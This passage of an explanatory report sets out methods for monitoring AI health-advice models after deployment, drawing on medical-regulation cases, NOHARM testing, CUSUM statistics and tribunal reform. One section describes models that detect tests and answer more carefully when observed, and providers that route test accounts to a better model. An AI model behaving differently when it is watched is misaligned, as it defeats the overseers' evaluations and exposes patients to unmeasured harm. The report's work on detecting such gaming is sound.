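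Shadow shopping tests the advice itself. The Australian regulator ASIC used real clients, but with posed clients researchers can decide in advance what good advice would be. In a 2012 American study by Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, trained auditors took invented portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers often steered the auditors towards more expensive, actively managed funds, even when their portfolios were already cheap and well diversified. Such studies are expensive, and with doctors they use up appointments that real patients need, but neither problem is serious with a chatbot.

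### Self-assessment by law firms in New South Wales

In 2001, New South Wales let law firms become companies with outside shareholders, provided they had "appropriate management systems". The law did not define these, so the state's legal regulator and the profession drew up ten objectives. Most were based on common complaints, such as delay, poor communication and unclear bills.

*Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive* (Fortney and Gordon, 2012) describes the procedure. The regulator sends a form to a director of each newly incorporated firm, who rates the firm on all ten objectives. If the ratings are satisfactory, nothing more happens. Otherwise, the regulator sends advice and asks for a progress report. It can also audit firms.

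*Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark, 2010) evaluated the scheme using self-assessments from 620 firms. After firms first assessed themselves, their complaint rates fell by about two-thirds, to about a third of the rate in unincorporated firms. The regulator called this "a huge drop" in its *Annual Report 2008-09*. Two of the three researchers were evaluating their own scheme, since Gordon worked for the regulator and Mark ran it.

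Self-assessment may have caused the fall. The regulator sent the form to every incorporated firm, not only to firms with a bad record, so the fall was probably not just unusually bad years giving way to ordinary ones. The researchers also concluded that incorporation alone could not explain it. But nobody chose at random which firms would assess themselves first, so other changes at around the same time may have contributed.

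Oddly, firms that rated themselves highly also had about as many complaints as those that did not. Parker and colleagues infer that firms learned from filling in the form, whatever their ratings. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the form had little to do with the fall in complaints. Or the ratings may have been unreliable, since 62% of firms declared themselves compliant on all ten objectives at the first attempt. An earlier study of 200 firms, however, found fewer complaints against firms that rated themselves highly.

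A bigger difficulty is that complaints are a poor measure of the quality of advice. A firm that starts returning calls and explaining its bills will receive fewer complaints even if its legal advice is no better. The researchers acknowledged that complaint rates mostly reflect service.

Evidence from Victoria, which also required incorporated firms to have management systems, is less encouraging. Sklar and colleagues found that lawyers in incorporated firms had 37% higher odds of a complaint than those in traditional firms, after adjusting for firm size and several other characteristics. They suggest that directors may be less careful because incorporation limits their personal liability. Their result casts doubt on the comparison between incorporated and unincorporated firms, but it does not contradict the fall in New South Wales, because they did not follow firms before and after a self-assessment.

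The study covered only incorporated firms, and the scheme began in the 2000s. An article from the Illinois State Bar Association (2016) overstates the finding and misdates the scheme, saying that complaints against attorneys had fallen by about two-thirds since the scheme began in the 1990s.

The design therefore shows only that complaints fell sharply after firms assessed themselves, and that self-assessment may have been part of the reason. The regulator could have learned much more by sending the form to a random half of the firms a year before the rest.

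A similar form for deployers of AI advisers would still be worth trying, because it takes little effort and prompts people to check their own systems. In Fortney and Gordon's survey of 141 firm directors, 71% said that their firm had revised its systems or policies when it first completed the form. A hospital that has to write down who can switch off its health-advice model outside working hours may discover that it has given nobody the ability to do so. But a completed form is not evidence that the model's answers are safe.

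### Posing as a user

Since February 2026, a task force in Pennsylvania's Department of State has been actively looking for chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. On 1 May the state sued the company behind Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) relies on a law that lets a court stop unlicensed medical practice without proof that it injured anyone.

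*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reports that a journalist then ran a similar check. He looked for popular companion and role-playing chatbots, described made-up symptoms to them and asked for a diagnosis. Chatbots on five sites claimed to have a licence to practise in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when he asked.

The reporter had to create the doctor character himself on some sites, so the test shows what these chatbots will do on request, not how often they mislead people seeking medical help. A false licence number is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can look it up in a public register, whereas judging an answer about warfarin takes a clinician.

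Testers posing as users can still check such answers cheaply. One tells the health-advice model in his first message that he takes warfarin, then asks about ibuprofen. Another mentions warfarin ten messages before asking about ibuprofen, and a third calls it by a brand name. If only the first gets the right answer, the provider learns that the model has a fault and something about when it occurs. The testers should repeat each question several times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

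### Rerunning fixed cases on every version

A provider can compare versions directly by giving each one the same set of cases. For medicine, the most thorough set is probably NOHARM, described in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It contains 100 cases in ten specialties, drawn from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with details changed to protect the patients. For each case, three doctors independently rated possible next steps, 4,249 across all the cases. They judged both the harm of taking a wrong step and the harm of leaving out a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three rated it severe.

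The 2026 version of the study covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Even the worst system was better than giving no advice, which would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. Users are unlikely to report these, just as the clients in ASIC's study overlooked the gaps in their retirement advice.

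The percentages are not injury rates. The cases are too difficult for a doctor to settle alone, and the grading often counts a step as missing if the model only implied it. A question from the public about a sore knee is usually easier, but the person asking is less able than a doctor to fill in what the model left out.

Wu and colleagues also wrote ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the variants, so a provider that tests only one version of each case will probably overestimate how well its model performs.

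Seventy percent of the cases are kept secret, since a developer could train a model on published ones. To test how such training would affect scores, two models were deliberately given the answers to the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the secret ones. None of the systems in the main comparison showed this pattern.

The researchers also typed some cases by hand into several clinical products. Wherever they could compare results, the product scored lower than the same system tested through the automated developer interface. The two rounds were some weeks apart, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, testers should use the app that patients use.

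A fixed set of test cases can only find the faults somebody thought to test for. If no case combines warfarin with ibuprofen, the faulty update will pass. The provider should therefore turn every confirmed complaint into a new case, with variants.

### Models that behave differently when tested

AI developers have found statements in models' written reasoning that a question looks like a test. A model that detects a test might answer it more carefully than it would answer a patient. The provider could also cheat, for example by sending questions from known test accounts to a better model. Volkswagen similarly equipped its diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

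Testers can make tests harder for the model to recognize by using ordinary accounts, careless spelling and questions adapted from real ones. But reading real conversations is the equivalent of measuring on the road, because the model has already answered before anyone selects them for review. If a version passes nearly all the test questions about blood thinners and fails a tenth of the real ones, somebody needs to find out why. The explanation may be innocent, since real users leave out facts that a tester would include, and their conversations are often longer.

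### Reading real conversations without exposing users

After each month ends, an outside auditor should pick conversations at random from the complete log. If the provider chose the sample, it could leave out embarrassing conversations. Software then removes names and contact details, and two clinicians independently grade each answer without knowing how the user rated it or whether anybody complained. A third clinician settles disagreements. The clinicians need the whole conversation, because the user may have mentioned warfarin long before asking about ibuprofen.

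The health-advice model's harm rate of 0.1% in the running example may be too low. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which doctors judged between 5% and 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Those rates are at least 50 times as high, although the running example counts only serious harm.

Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous, since a rare disease and a home town may together identify somebody. Reviewers should therefore have the same duty of confidentiality as doctors and work in a closed system that records what they open. Users should know about the reviews and be able to refuse. However, the people who refuse may be those with the most sensitive questions, so the auditor should check which topics are missing from the sample.

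Sometimes a reviewer will find a person who is still in danger, such as a man who started taking ibuprofen yesterday. The provider needs a way to warn him without revealing his identity to the reviewer.

Automated summaries offer more privacy and can cover every conversation. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model notes the subject of each conversation, software groups similar ones, and a model describes each group without personal details. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. Such a summary could show that 1% of conversations are about blood thinners, or that questions about a new drug have tripled. It can't show whether the advice was right, and the minimum size may hide rare problems. In monitoring, these summaries are mainly useful for choosing which subjects the expert reviewers should examine.

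### How many answers to read

If a share *p* of answers is harmful, the chance that *n* random answers include no harmful one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%, which gives:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

| Share of answers with the fault | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
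| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The faulty update causes 1,000 more harmful answers a month among the health-advice model's 1,000,000, or 1 in 1,000. Suppose that each conversation contains one answer, that 1% of conversations are about blood thinners, and that all the additional harmful answers come from those conversations. The fault then affects 1,000 of the 10,000 answers about blood thinners, or 10%. To be 95% sure of seeing the fault, a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 answers from the whole log, but only 29 about blood thinners. At five minutes per answer, that would take about two and a half hours instead of 250.

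Targeted checking saves time only if the provider knows which subjects to check. A random sample of 3,000 answers would include about 30 on blood thinners, and reading 29 answers on each of 100 equally common subjects would mean reading 2,900, almost as many. The provider should therefore rank subjects by how dangerous a mistake would be and by what the latest update changed. Covering 20 high-risk subjects would take 580 answers, or about 48 hours. The provider should also keep checking a smaller random sample from the whole log, because the ranking will sometimes be wrong.

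If experts read 3,000 random answers and find nothing seriously harmful, the true rate of seriously harmful answers could still be about 1 in 1,000, which is 1,000 a month if the system gives a million answers a month. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that experts can judge the cases in a sample but can't systematically find rare, severe failures by reviewing it. This is a good reason to use fixed cases and targeted samples as well.

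### Planting faults to test the reviewers

These sample sizes assume that reviewers recognise every harmful answer they read, but tired experts miss some, especially when nearly every answer is fine. The provider can measure how many they miss by planting answers it already knows are harmful. Airports test security staff this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

Suppose that an auditor adds 60 planted answers to a month's review.

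| Planted answers | Number | Reviewers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False statement, such as that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin | 20 | 19 |
| Essential warning left out | 20 | 13 |
| Sound advice that looks alarming | 20 | 1 |

Reviewers caught 32 of the 40 harmful answers, or 80%, but they caught only 65% of omissions, compared with 95% of other errors. If 80% of the model's real errors are omissions, roughly as in NOHARM, reviewers will catch only about 71% of all errors (0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 95%). To have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that occurs in 1 of 1,000 answers, they would then need to read about 4,200 answers, instead of the 3,000 needed if they caught every error. The estimate for omissions is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 85%, so the auditor should combine the results of several months.

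Planted faults have to resemble real ones. The auditor can reuse answers that experts have already confirmed as harmful, or take a sound answer and delete one warning. Reviewers should know that some answers are planted, but not which ones. The auditor has to remove the planted answers before calculating the model's harm rate, and they must never reach real users. To test the whole monitoring system, the provider can run a deliberately faulty version of the model in a closed environment with simulated users and time how long its staff take to notice.

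### When the grader is also an AI

Even a large team of experts can read only a tiny share of 1,000,000 answers, so providers will want AI models to grade the rest. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. Wu and colleagues compared their AI grader with three doctors on 1,410 labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the grader's agreement with the doctors averaged 0.80, slightly above the doctors' agreement with one another (0.78). Yet *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study in which different AI judges barely agreed on absolute scores (0.04 on a similar scale).

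The difference is probably due to the task. The NOHARM grader checks whether an answer contains steps that doctors have already rated, which is much easier than deciding from scratch how harmful an answer is. Providers should therefore give an AI grader specific questions, such as "Did the user mention a blood thinner?" and "Did the answer warn about bleeding?" Agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are right, because models may make the same mistake. A grader from another company is safer than a copy of the model that gave the advice.

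Even a good grader will raise many false alarms. Suppose one catches 90% of the health-advice model's 1,000 harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It will flag 900 harmful answers and about 20,000 sound ones, so only about 4% of its warnings will be right. The grader is still useful, because an expert who reads 500 flagged answers will find about 22 harmful ones, whereas 500 random answers would probably contain none.

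The 100 harmful answers that the grader misses are harder to find because they are scattered among about 979,000 that it passed. An expert would have to read nearly 30,000 of those to be 95% sure of finding a harmful one. It takes much less work to plant 200 known harmful answers and count how many the grader misses. The provider should repeat this test whenever it updates the grader, since an update can worsen a grader as well as an adviser.

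## Telling a faulty model from chance

Even good advisers get complaints if they have enough clients. The health-advice model gets 40 complaints a month about seriously harmful answers even when nothing new has gone wrong. Whoever monitors it has to decide when a rise in complaints, incident reports or audit failures is a signal, meaning it is too large to be explained by chance. Researchers have studied the same problem in doctors by predicting who will attract more complaints and by keeping a running score of bad outcomes.

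### Doctors who attract complaint after complaint

*Identification of doctors at risk of recurrent complaints* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2013) covers 18,907 complaints that patients filed against 11,148 doctors with Australian health complaints commissions between 2000 and 2011. Three percent of practising doctors accounted for 49% of the complaints, and 1% accounted for a quarter.

Chance alone would produce some of this concentration. There was roughly one complaint for every four doctors, and if complaints fell at random, the 3% of doctors with the most complaints would still receive about a quarter of them. The actual share was twice that, so chance can't explain all of it.

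The best predictor of another complaint was the number of complaints a doctor already had. After a third complaint, 57% of doctors faced another within two years, and after a fifth, 79% did. Among doctors with ten or more, 97% faced another within a year.

To estimate these risks, the researchers used an Andersen-Gill model, a form of survival analysis for events that can happen repeatedly. A doctor enters the analysis at his first complaint and stays in it after each later one, with an updated record. The model estimates his hazard, which is the rate at which he is attracting new complaints at a given moment:

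*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *β*₂*x*₂(*t*) + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard, or rate, for a reference doctor at time *t* after the first complaint. The *x* terms describe the doctor's characteristics, such as specialty, sex and number of complaints so far, and each multiplies the hazard. Doctors with two complaints had 1.9 times the hazard of doctors with one, those with five had 6.2 times, and those with ten or more had about 30 times. Plastic surgeons had twice the hazard of general practitioners (GPs), so a plastic surgeon with two complaints had about four times the hazard of an otherwise similar GP with one.

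All these figures count complaints, which don't establish incompetence. The commissions mostly settle disputes without deciding who was right, so the researchers couldn't tell which complaints had merit. Almost a quarter concerned communication, such as a doctor's manner. The researchers also counted doctors instead of patients, so a surgeon who operated twice as often could look twice as risky without being any worse. Differences between specialties are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Anaesthetists had a 35% lower hazard than GPs, but that doesn't prove they are more careful, since their patients are asleep for much of the work. The results were very similar when the researchers considered only the 10,010 complaints about more serious matters, such as poor clinical care, so trivial grievances probably don't explain the pattern.

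### Turning a complaint history into a score

Few regulators could run a survival analysis for every new complaint. In *The PRONE score*, Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2015) therefore built a simple scale from 0 to 21 points, using the doctor's specialty and sex, the number of complaints and the time since the previous one. A male GP whose fourth complaint came within six months of his third would score 10. In the group that scored 9 to 11, 59% of complaints were followed by another within two years.

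The score's c-statistic was 0.70, which means that when a complaint followed by another within two years was compared with one that was not, the first had the higher score about 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because the score was only moderately accurate, Spittal and colleagues suggested matching the severity of the response to the confidence of the prediction.

| Minimum score | Possible response | Repeat cases it catches | Other cases it leaves alone |
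|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A letter warning the doctor of the risk | 94% | 19% |
| 5 | A compulsory course | 69% | 58% |
| 12 | Referral to the medical board | 13% | 99% |

The same team later extended the tool to 14 health professions and 715,415 practitioners in *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* (Spittal, Bismark and Studdert, 2019). They also adjusted for the average clinical hours of each kind of practitioner, which partly corrected the earlier problem of counting practitioners without regard to how much they worked. The c-statistic rose to 0.77. Of the doctors above the high-risk threshold, 93% got another complaint within two years, but these were only 18% of all doctors who got one. Only 6% of nurses above their own threshold got another complaint, because complaints about nurses are rare.

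Neither study tested whether acting on a high score protects patients. Such a score would also work poorly for AI advisers. We can learn something about a doctor from three complaints in a career, but the health-advice model gets three in just over two days, and an update may fix the faults behind them or add new ones. A provider needs to know whether the complaint rate has changed, and for which version, topic and group of users.

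### Keeping a running score

Anyone who checks a complaint count every day will eventually see an alarming run. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes his calculation of this effect for clinical trials. In his example, testing the data ten times at the 5% significance level raised the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%.

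Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. As Lauritzen (2004) explains in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the observer has three choices after each new observation: conclude that there is no problem, conclude that there is one, or keep watching. To look for a doubling in the rate of some event, the observer keeps this score:

score = 0.693 × (events observed) − (events expected)

The number 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If 20 of a doctor's patients have died by the time 10 deaths would be normal, the score is 3.9, which means that 20 deaths would be about 48 times as likely at double the normal death rate as at the normal rate. If only 10 have died, the score is −3.1.

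A long good record can make the score so low that a sudden deterioration takes years to show up. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero. Factories used CUSUMs first, and *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted them to surgery, where the death of a patient who was already very ill should add less to the score than the death of a healthy one.

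### Harold Shipman's patients and Bristol's heart surgery

Harold Shipman was an English GP who killed patients with injections of diamorphine until his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes an earlier review that compared the number of death certificates he had signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected based on other local GPs. Among patients aged 65 or over, the excess was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims in that age group the inquiry later confirmed.

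In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a sequential test to deaths among Shipman's older patients. The test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors they compared him with. The earlier date is 13 years before his arrest, but nobody was collecting death rates for individual GPs at the time.

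The alarm would also have sounded for innocent doctors. Researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUMs for 1,009 GPs, using data from 1993 to 1999 and an alarm threshold of 3. Twelve GPs crossed it, including Shipman, whose figures were not the most extreme. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. At the same rate, the system would have flagged about 290 innocent doctors among the 27,000 GPs in England and Wales. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the deaths of babies at an English hospital, Shipman's signal appeared in these data about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

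Picking out 12 of 1,009 doctors for a closer look is still useful if that look is fair and discreet. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using such a chart as a screening tool. *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (2008) reports less encouraging results. Practices changed so often that the researchers could model only three years of monitoring. Over that time, CUSUMs reliably detected more than half of simulated killers only when each caused about ten excess deaths a year, with more than 15% false alarms. AI models change much faster than medical practices, but they also generate far more data.

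Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues also tested the records of babies who had heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995. Their method could have raised an alarm there after the publication of a 1991 national register of heart operations. It raised no alarm about a team of surgeons in London who operated on adults. The timing at Bristol suggests that detecting a problem depends heavily on having an outside comparison. A test that compares a model only with its own past can't detect a fault that was present at release.

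England's health service now uses CUSUMs to monitor maternity units. According to NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025), an amber alert means 95% confidence that a rise in bad outcomes is real, and a red alert means 99%. The unit then has eight working days to carry out a safety check. The system counts stillbirths and newborn deaths at full term because, according to NHS England's *Annex 4*, poor care often causes them, known medical conditions seldom do, and hospitals record them consistently. An AI provider should use similar criteria to choose what it counts. For example, it is better to count answers that an expert has confirmed missed a dangerous drug interaction than to count unhappy users.

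### A test for the health-advice model

The provider first decides what chance of error it will accept, for example a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real doubling. The alarm then sounds when the score reaches ln(0.90 / 0.01), or about 4.5. If the score falls to ln(0.10 / 0.99), or about −2.3, the provider concludes that the rate has not doubled. The calculation assumes that complaints arrive independently, as in a Poisson process.

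The faulty update raises complaints from 40 a month to 80. In the nine days after the update, the provider receives about 24 complaints instead of the expected 12. The score is then 0.693 × 24 − 12 = 4.6, which is high enough to sound the alarm. On a topic where complaints rise from 2 to 4 a month, it takes about six months to reach the same counts. Both times are averages, so the alarm may take longer by chance.

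In either case, about 300 additional people receive seriously harmful answers before the alarm, because it takes 12 additional complaints to trigger it and only 4% of these answers lead to a complaint. If a better report button raised that rate to 10%, about 120 additional people would receive them. Collecting more complaints therefore protects users even if the statistical test stays the same.

The 1% figure applies to one test that stops at either boundary. A provider has to monitor the model for as long as it is in use, so a CUSUM is more suitable, but false alarms will then recur. With the threshold at 4.5, a model that never got worse would set off the alarm roughly every nine months. That rate is tolerable if an alarm only requires an expert to spend two hours reading 24 transcripts, but far too high if every alarm takes the model out of service.

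### When complaints rise but the model has not changed

If the health-advice model grows from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 answers a month, complaints double to 80 and the alarm sounds in nine days, although the advice is no worse. Any growth above 44% will eventually set off an unadjusted test for a doubling. The provider should therefore calculate the expected number of complaints from exposure, the number of answers in which harm could have occurred. At 40 complaints per million answers, it should expect 80 from two million.

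The expected number of complaints also depends on the kind of question users ask. A hospital whose patients take many medicines will see more dangerous errors than a fitness app using the same model, just as a GP with many care-home patients will see more deaths. The provider should calculate expected complaints separately for each topic and deployer, then add them up.

News coverage is harder to correct for. After a story about a chatbot that harmed somebody, users might report 8% of harmful answers instead of 4%, and complaints would double with no change in the model or its use. A fall in reporting is more dangerous, because if users went from reporting 4% of harmful answers to 2% just as the number of harmful answers doubled, the provider would still receive 40 complaints a month.

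Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count of AI incidents depends on how willing people are to report, how much the AI is used and how much harm each use causes. They recommend estimating trends in harm and use separately, and drawing no conclusion if the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100. For example, a public database contained two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Some entries summarised many conversations at once, so the researchers estimate that the 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 cases, which makes the count of entries almost meaningless.

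A provider can tell whether publicity or a faulty update caused a rise in complaints more easily than someone using a public database can. Publicity tends to raise complaints about every version and topic, including conversations from months ago, whereas a faulty update affects conversations after its release. Random audits also help because their results don't depend on whether users complain.

The cleanest comparison is to run both versions at the same time, with the update given to a randomly chosen half of users. Publicity and growth should then affect both halves about equally. In a month, the old version would draw about 20 complaints and the faulty one about 40. If the two were equally safe, the chance of at least 40 of the 60 complaints falling on the new version would be under 1%. A new version that is ruder but no less safe could also draw more complaints, so an expert should still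 confirm that the complaints are about harmful advice.

### Hundreds of tests at once

A provider that follows 50 topics in each of 10 user groups runs 500 tests on every version. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the provider should expect about five false alarms even when the version is sound. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. This raises the alarm threshold from 4.5 to ln(0.90 / 0.00002), or about 10.7, so the provider waits longer for every real alarm.

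| What the provider watches | Complaints a month, before and after | Average time to alarm, one test | Average time to alarm, 500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 40 → 80 | 9 days | 3 weeks |
| One topic | 2 → 4 | 6 months | 14 months |
| One of 500 equal combinations of topic and group | 0.08 → 0.16 | 12 years | 29 years |
| Blood thinners, with all the harm from the faulty update | 0.4 → 40.4 | 5 days | 12 days |

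Testing complaints separately in 500 topics has almost no chance of revealing a fault that only doubles the harm in one topic. It works well when a fault is concentrated, as in the warfarin case, because seven complaints are striking for a topic that normally gets one every ten weeks. The provider should therefore always test the total number of complaints, and add separate tests for the most dangerous topics and for whatever the latest update changed.

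Strictly limiting false alarms can delay the detection of real faults, and the delay is not always worth it. The Imperial College researchers proposed estimating the share of alarms that would be false, so that a regulator could decide how many wasted investigations to accept. Reading a few transcripts takes an AI provider so little effort that, for topics where a mistake can kill, it might be acceptable for nine in ten alarms to be false.

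### Finding the group that is being harmed

A model's errors may fall mainly on one group of users, none of whom can tell that others have had the same experience. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal harms nobody expected, but that someone has to combine them before anyone can act.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a way to tell a faulty model from chance as reports arrive. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of all users. If a group makes up 10% of users but sends 25% of reports, it is overrepresented by a factor of 2.5. The group may just report harm more readily, so the researchers also derive a minimum for its actual risk. If a group is overrepresented by at least a factor *β*, and its ratio of reports to actual harm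 is at most *b* times the average, its risk of harm is at least *β*/*b* times the average. For example, a group that is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75 and over-reports by at most 25% has at least 1.4 times the average risk.

One of their tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets, report by report, that the group is overrepresented. If it is not, his money is unlikely ever to grow large. The alarm sounds when his dollar total reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, that is $290.

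Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They used the betting test to look for groups overrepresented by at least a factor of two. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later research confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. However, the researchers knew in advance to look at myocarditis, and a real monitor would have had to choose it from among many side effects.

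The second, harder trial used real mortgage decisions but simulated complaints. With 115 groups, the betting test needed an average of about 400 to 640 reports to find a group overrepresented by a factor of 1.2. For a factor of 1.8, it needed thousands. A faster, approximate test sometimes went wrong when applicants with weak finances were the most likely to complain. In one such setting, the first group it flagged had on average only 5% more unjustified refusals than the whole population. Correcting for testing many groups caused little delay, because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

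Neither trial involved AI advice, where the bigger danger may be missing harm to a group that rarely complains. In the earlier example, where the faulty update harmed only older users, their complaints rose from 7 out of 40 a month to 20 out of 53. If half of all users are older, they still make up only 38% of complaints, so a comparison with their share of users would never flag them. The test on the total would usually miss the fault too, because total complaints rose by only a third. But complaints from older users almost tripled, so a separate test that compares them with their own past rate would detect the fault in just under three weeks.

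## Investigating a report and deciding what to do

After a statistical alarm or a serious report opens a case, somebody has to find out what happened, judge how dangerous it is and decide whether to act. Licensing boards often make mistakes at this stage because their members identify with the accused, know little about his history and have no written standard to apply, and all three problems occurred in one Tennessee hearing.

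### A doctor with "a good heart"

In July 2019 Michael Lapaglia, the doctor mentioned earlier who had sold prescriptions under his partner's name, asked Tennessee's medical board to let him practise again. By then he had pleaded guilty to two federal felonies. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) reconstructs the hearing.

Two of the three panel members were practising doctors. The member who led the discussion was on his second day, after a two-hour orientation. Nobody had given him the statutes he was supposed to apply or told him which sanctions the board could impose. He concluded that Lapaglia had "a good heart", and the panel restored the licence with fewer restrictions than it had before the prescription scheme.

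The panel never heard about two earlier episodes. North Carolina's board had charged Lapaglia over an alleged inappropriate relationship with a hospitalised 16-year-old. He did not respond, his licence there lapsed, and the board later dismissed the case. In 2010, while working in an emergency department, he medically paralysed suspected drug dealers so that police could have them searched without a warrant or consent. A federal appeals court said one of these searches shocked the conscience. The North Carolina file was in a public online database, and the court's decision was also public.

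### What Britain changed after Shipman

Until the early 2000s, British doctors judged one another in much the same way. The General Medical Council (GMC), which registers the country's doctors, struck off Harold Shipman only after a court had sentenced him to life in prison for murder. The Shipman Inquiry concluded that whenever the rules gave the council a choice, it put fairness to the doctor ahead of protecting patients.

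The GMC still investigates doctors, but a separate tribunal now decides the serious cases. Two case examiners, at most one of them a doctor, must agree on whether to close a case, give a warning or send it to the tribunal. The tribunal's panels usually consist of a lawyer, a doctor and a lay person, all trained and paid. They decide whether the misconduct happened, then whether the doctor is fit to practise now, and only then what sanction would protect the public. They must follow published guidance, and a doctor cannot avoid the hearing by negotiating a private settlement.

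A tribunal can also issue an interim order suspending or restricting a doctor during the investigation. In 2015 Katy McAllister gave a friend an opioid painkiller and a sedative, and the friend died that evening. An interim order barred McAllister from working as a doctor while the criminal case continued. A jury acquitted her of homicide, but she was guilty of drug offences. In 2017 a tribunal suspended her, accepting that she had taken vials of another sedative home from work by accident. Batch numbers later suggested that she had taken vials home several times, and in 2020 a new tribunal struck her off. The final decision took more than five years, but the interim order protected patients well before then.

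Published guidance has not ended the disagreements. The BBC's *New guidance on doctors' sexual misconduct cases* reports that tribunals suspended some doctors whom the GMC wanted to strike off. Since November 2025, tribunals have had a range of sanctions for each type of case and level of risk. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the range for sexual misconduct is a suspension of up to six months at the lower level, a suspension of six to 12 months at the medium level, and anything from a 12-month suspension to permanent removal at the higher level. To choose the level, the tribunal considers the seriousness of the proven facts, the context, and how the doctor has responded (General Medical Council, 2025).

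In February 2026 the Court of Appeal warned against applying such guidance mechanically. Kingsley Napley's *Sanctions Guidance is not a score sheet* (2026) describes the case of a surgeon who had made sexual and racist remarks and touched junior colleagues. The GMC argued for striking him off because seven of the ten factors listed in the older guidance were present. The court upheld a 12-month suspension. It said that one act can fit several labels, such as sexual misconduct, abuse of seniority and damage to the profession's reputation, so adding up the labels counts the same act more than once.

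### Comparing Tennessee with the United Kingdom

Allensworth and Gallagher compared how often the two systems imposed severe sanctions. They coded a sanction as severe if it stopped the doctor from practising, whether through suspension, revocation, voluntary surrender of the licence or retirement. Fines, compulsory courses, reprimands and probation counted as modest.

| | Tennessee | United Kingdom |
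|---|---|---|
| Period | 2016–2020 | 2019–2020 |
| Cases | 264 | 218 |
| Ended in a severe sanction | 149 (56%) | 192 (88%) |
| Severe sanctions for sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Severe sanctions for fraud | 63% | 89% |
| Complaints in 2018 | 1 for every 7 doctors | 1 for every 30 |
| Doctors who received a serious penalty in 2018 | 1 in 535 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Serious penalties per 100 complaints in 2018 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

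The gap between 56% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The coding probably makes Tennessee look stricter than it was, because a doctor who quietly negotiated his retirement counts the same as one who lost his license after a public hearing.

However, British case examiners resolve many milder cases without a tribunal, whereas the Tennessee figures include doctors who only had to pay a fine or take a course. British tribunals would therefore impose severe sanctions in a higher share of their cases even if both systems treated similar cases the same way. Comparing cases by offence only partly solves this, since some frauds are much worse than others.

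The share of doctors who were seriously punished was also more than twice as large in Tennessee. Allensworth and Gallagher suspect that Tennessee's doctors commit more misconduct because American doctors can profit from selling prescriptions or performing needless operations. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the difference in misconduct.

Even a fair comparison of sanctions would not show which country's patients were safer, because a tribunal could strike off every doctor it saw while dangerous doctors whom nobody had referred kept working. The fuller information British tribunals receive about a doctor's past is easier to defend than their severity, since it would have helped in the Lapaglia case whatever the right sanction was.

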